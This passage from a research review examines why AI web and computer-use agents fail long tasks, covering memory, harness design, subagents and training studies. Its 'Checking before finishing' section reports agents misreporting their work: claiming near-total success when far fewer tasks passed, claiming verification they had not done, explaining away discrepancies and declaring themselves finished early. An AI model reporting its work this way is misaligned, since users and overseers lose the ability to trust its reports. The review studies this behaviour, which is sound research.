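Replicas avoid most of this. Researchers can reset them before each run so that every agent gets the same pages. But replicas also lose much of what makes live sites difficult. Yuan and colleagues criticise WebArena and similar benchmarks for being too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. They add simulated versions of all three to the *WebForge* sites, which makes the pages more realistic while keeping them repeatable. The researchers still decide which problems an agent meets and how often,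 so its score may not match what users experience. A replica hosted by someone else can also become unavailable. *PersonaCUABench* leaves out three tasks because the server for one of the REAL replicas was unreachable.

Drift also makes it harder to compare agents tested at different times. If a new agent scores lower on *Odysseys* than Opus 4.6 did in spring 2026, it may be weaker, or some of the sites may have started blocking automated visitors since then. Running Opus 4.6 again alongside the new agent would help distinguish between these explanations.

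## Which changes to the agent improve long tasks

When failed runs suggest an explanation, researchers can test it by changing one part of the agent. For example, if agents fail long tasks because they forget what they have found, better notes should help more on long tasks than on short ones.

Almost any improvement to an agent helps more on long tasks than on short ones. Under the pⁿ model, raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.5% adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate on 10-step tasks and 17 on 50-step tasks, even though the change has nothing to do with task length. A larger gain on long tasks is therefore evidence of a cause specific to them only if it exceeds what the model predicts. Many studies report only an average over all their tasks, which isn't enough to check this.

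### Reading pages less often

Gaur and Lane blame failures on long tasks on agents rereading the whole page before every action, even one that only fills in an email address, rather than on a lack of room to store what they read. Their proposed remedy, Signal-Driven Observation, works like this:

1. A separate model call reads the whole page and returns a short list of the elements that matter for the task, with each one's purpose and current value.
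2. The main model never sees the full page. It receives the task, these lists and a record of its own actions, and plans several actions ahead.
3. After each action, a simple program checks for four signals: the web address changed, a new menu or dialog appeared, the action failed, or the page changed for an unrelated reason, such as a cookie notice.
4. If there is no signal, the browser carries out the next planned action. If there is one, the separate call reads the page again and the main model makes a new plan.

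In their example, the agent has to buy wireless headphones for under $200. The results page lists 48 products, and the reading call returns only the six that fit. The purchase takes 12 actions and six readings. The main model makes a new plan after each reading, so the agent still needs about 12 model calls, but only half of them involve a full page.

Gaur and Lane imagined both this run and the failed run they compare it with, in which an ordinary agent buys wired headphones for $350. The paper contains no experiments, so it has no measured gains or ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). They also point out that some errors trigger no signal, such as choosing the wrong option in a menu. In the Tesla task, reading the price of the wrong version of the car wouldn't trigger one either.

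Other researchers have tested whether agents do better when they read less. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a method that shortened the pages agents read by 43% and raised success by 2.3 points, averaged over four models. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) found in *Read More, Think More* that the effect depends on the model. They gave agents either the accessibility tree or the page's full HTML, which was about eight times as long for GPT-5.1.

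| Model | Accessibility tree | Full HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

The stronger models seem to have used the layout information in the HTML, for example to avoid clicking an element that another one covered. A short list of relevant elements could leave such details out. The weaker models more often tried to use elements that didn't exist.

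Enomoto and colleagues also added the four previous pages to the agent's input. Success rose in all nine configurations they tested, by 0.3 to 10.9 points, which suggests that the old pages helped more than they distracted. However, their 330 tasks all used one workplace platform and allowed at most 15 steps, so old pages might still lower success in a run of 100 steps.

None of these tests changed how often the agent reads the page, which is the new part of Gaur and Lane's proposal. Testing this would take four versions of the same agent, which receive either full pages or short lists, either after every action or only after a signal. Running all four on short and long tasks would show whether either change reduces the decline.

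### Keeping notes

*AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the page view the same and changed what agents carried over from earlier steps. The model chooses an action, then writes a note about anything it may need later. The harness adds the note to a list and discards the page. The agent cannot edit or delete notes.

They compared this with keeping the agent's past reasoning and actions, and with keeping one set of notes that the agent rewrites at every step. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 with each method and ran every task five times, with a limit of 30 steps. The percentages imply 127 tasks, of which only six involved several websites.

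| What the agent keeps | 9B model | 27B model | Multi-site runs, 9B | Multi-site runs, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% | 10 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Notes it rewrites | 32.8% | 46.8% | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Notes it can only add to | 36.9% | 48.8% | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

For the smaller model, changing what the agent kept shifted results by more than eight points, although every version saw the same kind of page. This suggests that storage matters as well as reading. But Gaur and Lane are right that capacity wasn't the limit, since the notes and current page together came to only about 7,400 tokens by step 30. The larger model's gain from permanent notes over rewritten ones is small enough to be due to chance.

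The multi-site results can't show whether notes help more when a task crosses websites. Permanent notes beat rewritten ones by one run at each model size, and all 30 runs come from the same six tasks.

Agents sometimes lost information when they rewrote their notes. In one task, the agent had to find every reviewer who mentioned that a product resisted fingerprints. It noted a reviewer called Rachel, scrolled down, found a second reviewer, and dropped Rachel when it rewrote its notes. Agents also lost their record of failed actions, which caused some of the loops. After the browser rejected an invalid action, agents that rewrote their notes tried it again six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for agents with permanent notes.

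Better training examples raised the 9B model's score with rewritten notes from 32.8% to 35.6%, so models can learn to rewrite notes without losing as much. Permanent notes can be wrong because the agent writes each one before it sees the result of its action. In one run, it noted that it still had to upvote a post it had already upvoted, and the wrong note stayed in its list.

The untrained models did much better when they kept every page than when they relied on their own notes. The 27B model scored 45.4% with the full history and 35.8% with notes, even though the full history had reached about 90,000 tokens by step 30. Accumulated pages are therefore not always as harmful as Gaur and Lane suggest, at least over 30 steps.

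*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) divided customer-service tasks into four groups by number of turns and found that the advantage of its memory system did not shrink as tasks got longer. The paper attributes failures on long tasks to agents failing to make required changes rather than failing to find the right information. An advantage that only stays the same is weak evidence that poor memory is why agents fail more often on longer tasks, since even a general improvement should help more as tasks get longer.

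Allowing an agent a few more steps can also help more than adding a memory system. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a plain agent with 15 steps on WebArena outperformed agents with any of three skill or memory add-ons. The plain agent did worse with only 10 steps, so the step limit was a large part of its problem.

### Separating the work from the record of progress

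Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, go further and split the agent into three roles, usually played by the same model:

- The manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It chooses the next subtask but can't see or operate the computer.
- The executor carries out that subtask. It starts with a fresh history each time and has up to 30 minutes.
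- The auditor inspects the result without changing anything. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning or the steps it took.

The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it. The cycle can repeat up to 25 times. This design addresses long histories, poor state tracking and false reports of success, which are all suspected causes of failure.

On a 34-task subset of *OSWorld 2.0*, the harness raised the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 7 (20.6%) to 12 (35.3%), and its partial score from 55.8% to 66.9%. (The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit the same counts out of 35.) Even if the 12 tasks include all of the original 7, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The subset also seems easier than the full benchmark, on which Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks in the same single-action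 mode.

The harness also gave the agent access to the command line, which let it read or edit a file directly instead of clicking through a program. The baseline agent worked only through the screen. The improvement could come from command-line access, the three roles, or the additional work the agent was allowed to do.

Ma and colleagues ran other tests that make some of these explanations less likely:

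| Benchmark | Model | Tools before → after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Screen → screen and command line | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Screen → screen and command line | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Screen and command line in both | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Command line in both | 69.7% | 77.2% |

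WeaveBench provides the strongest evidence, because the agent completed about 33 more tasks with the same model and tools. But the agent also used 2.3 times as many tokens, which may explain part of the gain. On Terminal-Bench the gain was smaller and the agent used 24% fewer tokens, so higher token use can't fully explain that gain.

The separate record helped on one WeaveBench task. The original agent noticed that a dialog in the network tool Wireshark wasn't responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the manager recorded the failure and what evidence was still missing, and later executors collected that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

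These comparisons add all three roles at once, so they can't show which one helped. Ma and colleagues also break down their gains by type of task rather than by length. In Terminal-Bench, short analytical tasks had smaller gains and occasional losses, which fits the idea that the harness mainly helps with long work, but those tasks differ from the others in more than length.

### Checking before finishing

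When agents fail a task, they very often report success. In *WebPageBench* (2026), several browser agents reported finishing about 99% of 152 tasks, but only 70% to 79% passed. These runs averaged 10 to 14 steps, so false reports of success are not specific to long tasks. They may do more damage in long tasks, because later work can depend on a subtask the agent wrongly treats as finished.

Asking an agent to check its own work may not be enough. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed command-line tasks, and in every one the agent claimed in its final report that it had verified each requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away. The agent had mostly kept its intermediate progress, so better notes would probably not have prevented these failures.

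Researchers who removed only an agent's checks measured a small effect. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent without its checks after each action lost two points out of 49 on tasks in a word processor and an image editor. Each version ran only once, so the difference could be due to chance, and the tasks are too short to provide much evidence about long ones.

A check can catch a misreading only if the agent returns to the page it misread. If an agent misreads the Tesla lease price and then rereads its own notes, the rental search and the comparison will still seem correct.

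Supplying a plan made a much larger difference in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished before completing the required work. When the agents received a verified route through each of the 47 cases, Gemini Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%. Without a supplied route, pass rates were clearly lower on cases with longer routes.

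The agents could evidently carry out these long sequences once they knew what to do, so accumulated slips can explain only a small part of their failures. However, a route may include information that the agent would otherwise have to discover, so the gain may not be due to better planning alone. The tasks also differ from web errands, and a similar test with *Odysseys* would need a verified route for each live site.

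### Subagents for parallel items

Because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both failed every task with 10 to 30 venues, Jang and colleagues suggest dividing such tasks among subagents, but they did not test this. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a lead agent assigns each subagent a part of the search, and the subagents work at the same time, each with its own history. When all have finished, the lead agent combines their results and decides what to do next. In the baseball trip, one subagent could look up the games in Boston without the details of 29 other stadiums in its history.

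Subagents would also ease the limit of about three steps per stadium if each had its own step budget, but they wouldn't make each search more accurate. At 98% accuracy per stadium, a check that caught and corrected half the errors would raise the chance of getting all 30 games right from 55% to 74%.

Combining the subagents' results can cause problems. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), working in parallel improved efficiency most for web searches and online shopping, where each subagent had its own browser. When several subagents had to edit one document, they interfered with one another's work and the success rate was only 10%. The baseball task ends in a shared document, so it would probably be better for the lead agent to write it.

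The benefit of subagents also depends on how much extra work they do. In the programming tests in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a team overtook a single agent only after spending about four times what the single agent spent on average. Subagents helped more on hard tasks than on easy ones, which fits Jang and colleagues' suggestion. But on 10 of 30 tasks, repeating the comparison changed whether subagents helped or hurt.

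*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tried to separate the effect of dividing work among agents from the effect of doing more work, using agents that answer questions from databases and documents. Dividing the work helped GPT-5.5 most, by 37 to 47 points on four benchmarks. On three of those, GPT-5.5 alone had answered 89% to 99% of the questions without looking anything up. Forcing the single agent to look things up, or to make as many calls as the team, produced only 7% to 37% of the improvement. Much of the benefit still came from correcting an agent that hardly investigated. That problem is more like GPT-5.4's tendency to end *Odysseys* runs after writing a plan than the difficulty of tracking 30 stadiums.

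### Training on parts of long tasks

Agents may also fail long tasks because they have rarely completed one in training. In reinforcement learning, a web agent usually earns a reward only if it completes the whole task, so it learns nothing from a run that completes most of the steps but not all of them.

In *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026) try to use these failed runs with a method called SCOPE. Another model splits each run into subtasks and decides which ones succeeded. Suppose the agent reached a shop's order page but then failed to sort the orders. SCOPE stores the route to the order page as a skill and the failed sorting as a warning. On the next attempt, it replays the route, uses the warning to choose a different action, and lets the agent continue from there. Once these pieces form a complete solution, the agent trains on it.

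Saving progress lets an agent succeed much more often during training. If a task has ten critical decisions and the agent gets each right half the time, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to complete the task from the start. If it can resume after each correct decision, it needs about 20 attempts, two per decision.

The trained agents then have to complete new tasks without replaying saved routes. For each model, the table compares them with agents trained by the best other method that Feng and colleagues list.

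| Benchmark | Model | Best alternative | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| WebVoyager | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| WebVoyager | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 42.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 85.2% |

The WebArena-Lite percentages are consistent with a test set of 129 tasks, so Llama's gain would be about 11 tasks. Performance fell when the researchers removed any of the three components: finding skills, choosing which to combine, or using the warnings.

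Feng and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks that needed longer runs, which supports the idea that lack of practice is a cause. But they measured length by the shortest successful run of any model and left out tasks that no model solved, so the hardest long tasks are missing. Runs were limited to 30 steps on WebArena-Lite and fewer on the other two benchmarks, far below the 100 steps of *Odysseys*. A general improvement in reliability would also produce some of the extra gain on longer tasks.

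Practising short skills doesn't automatically teach an agent to combine them. In *Back to Basics* (2026), an agent trained on one or two basic skills at a time learned to stop too early, and its median run on Online-Mind2Web fell from 100 steps to 14. It stopped early because it didn't know how to continue. When the researchers removed the final "done" step from its training examples, the agent no longer ended runs early, but its success rate did not improve significantly. On WebArena-Lite, the rate went from 20.3% to 22.5%, while the paper's full system, MiniWebAgent, reached 36.4%.

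More varied training could also help. For *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) built software that explores a real website and creates a working local copy, which a separate model compares with the original. They made 244 copies and trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 runs from such sites, averaging about ten steps each.

On 44 easy *Odysseys* tasks, the number of perfect runs rose from two to four, which could easily be luck, and the share of rubric items satisfied rose from 19.7% to 26.0%. The gain was clearer on REAL, a set of replica sites, where the model completed 31 of 91 tasks instead of 22. Neither result shows that the training helps with long tasks in particular. In a separate comparison on 189 *Odysseys* tasks of all difficulty levels, a model trained on a smaller set of these runs completed one task perfectly, and models trained on data from two other sources completed none.

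Training can achieve far more than this. UI-Venus-2-9B, which also started from Qwen3.5-9B, reached 62.0% on all of *Odysseys*. The low scores in Xie and colleagues' test may also be due in large part to the harness. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-9B completed 4.5% of the easy tasks in Xie and colleagues' setup, compared with 31.1% in Jang and colleagues' original test.
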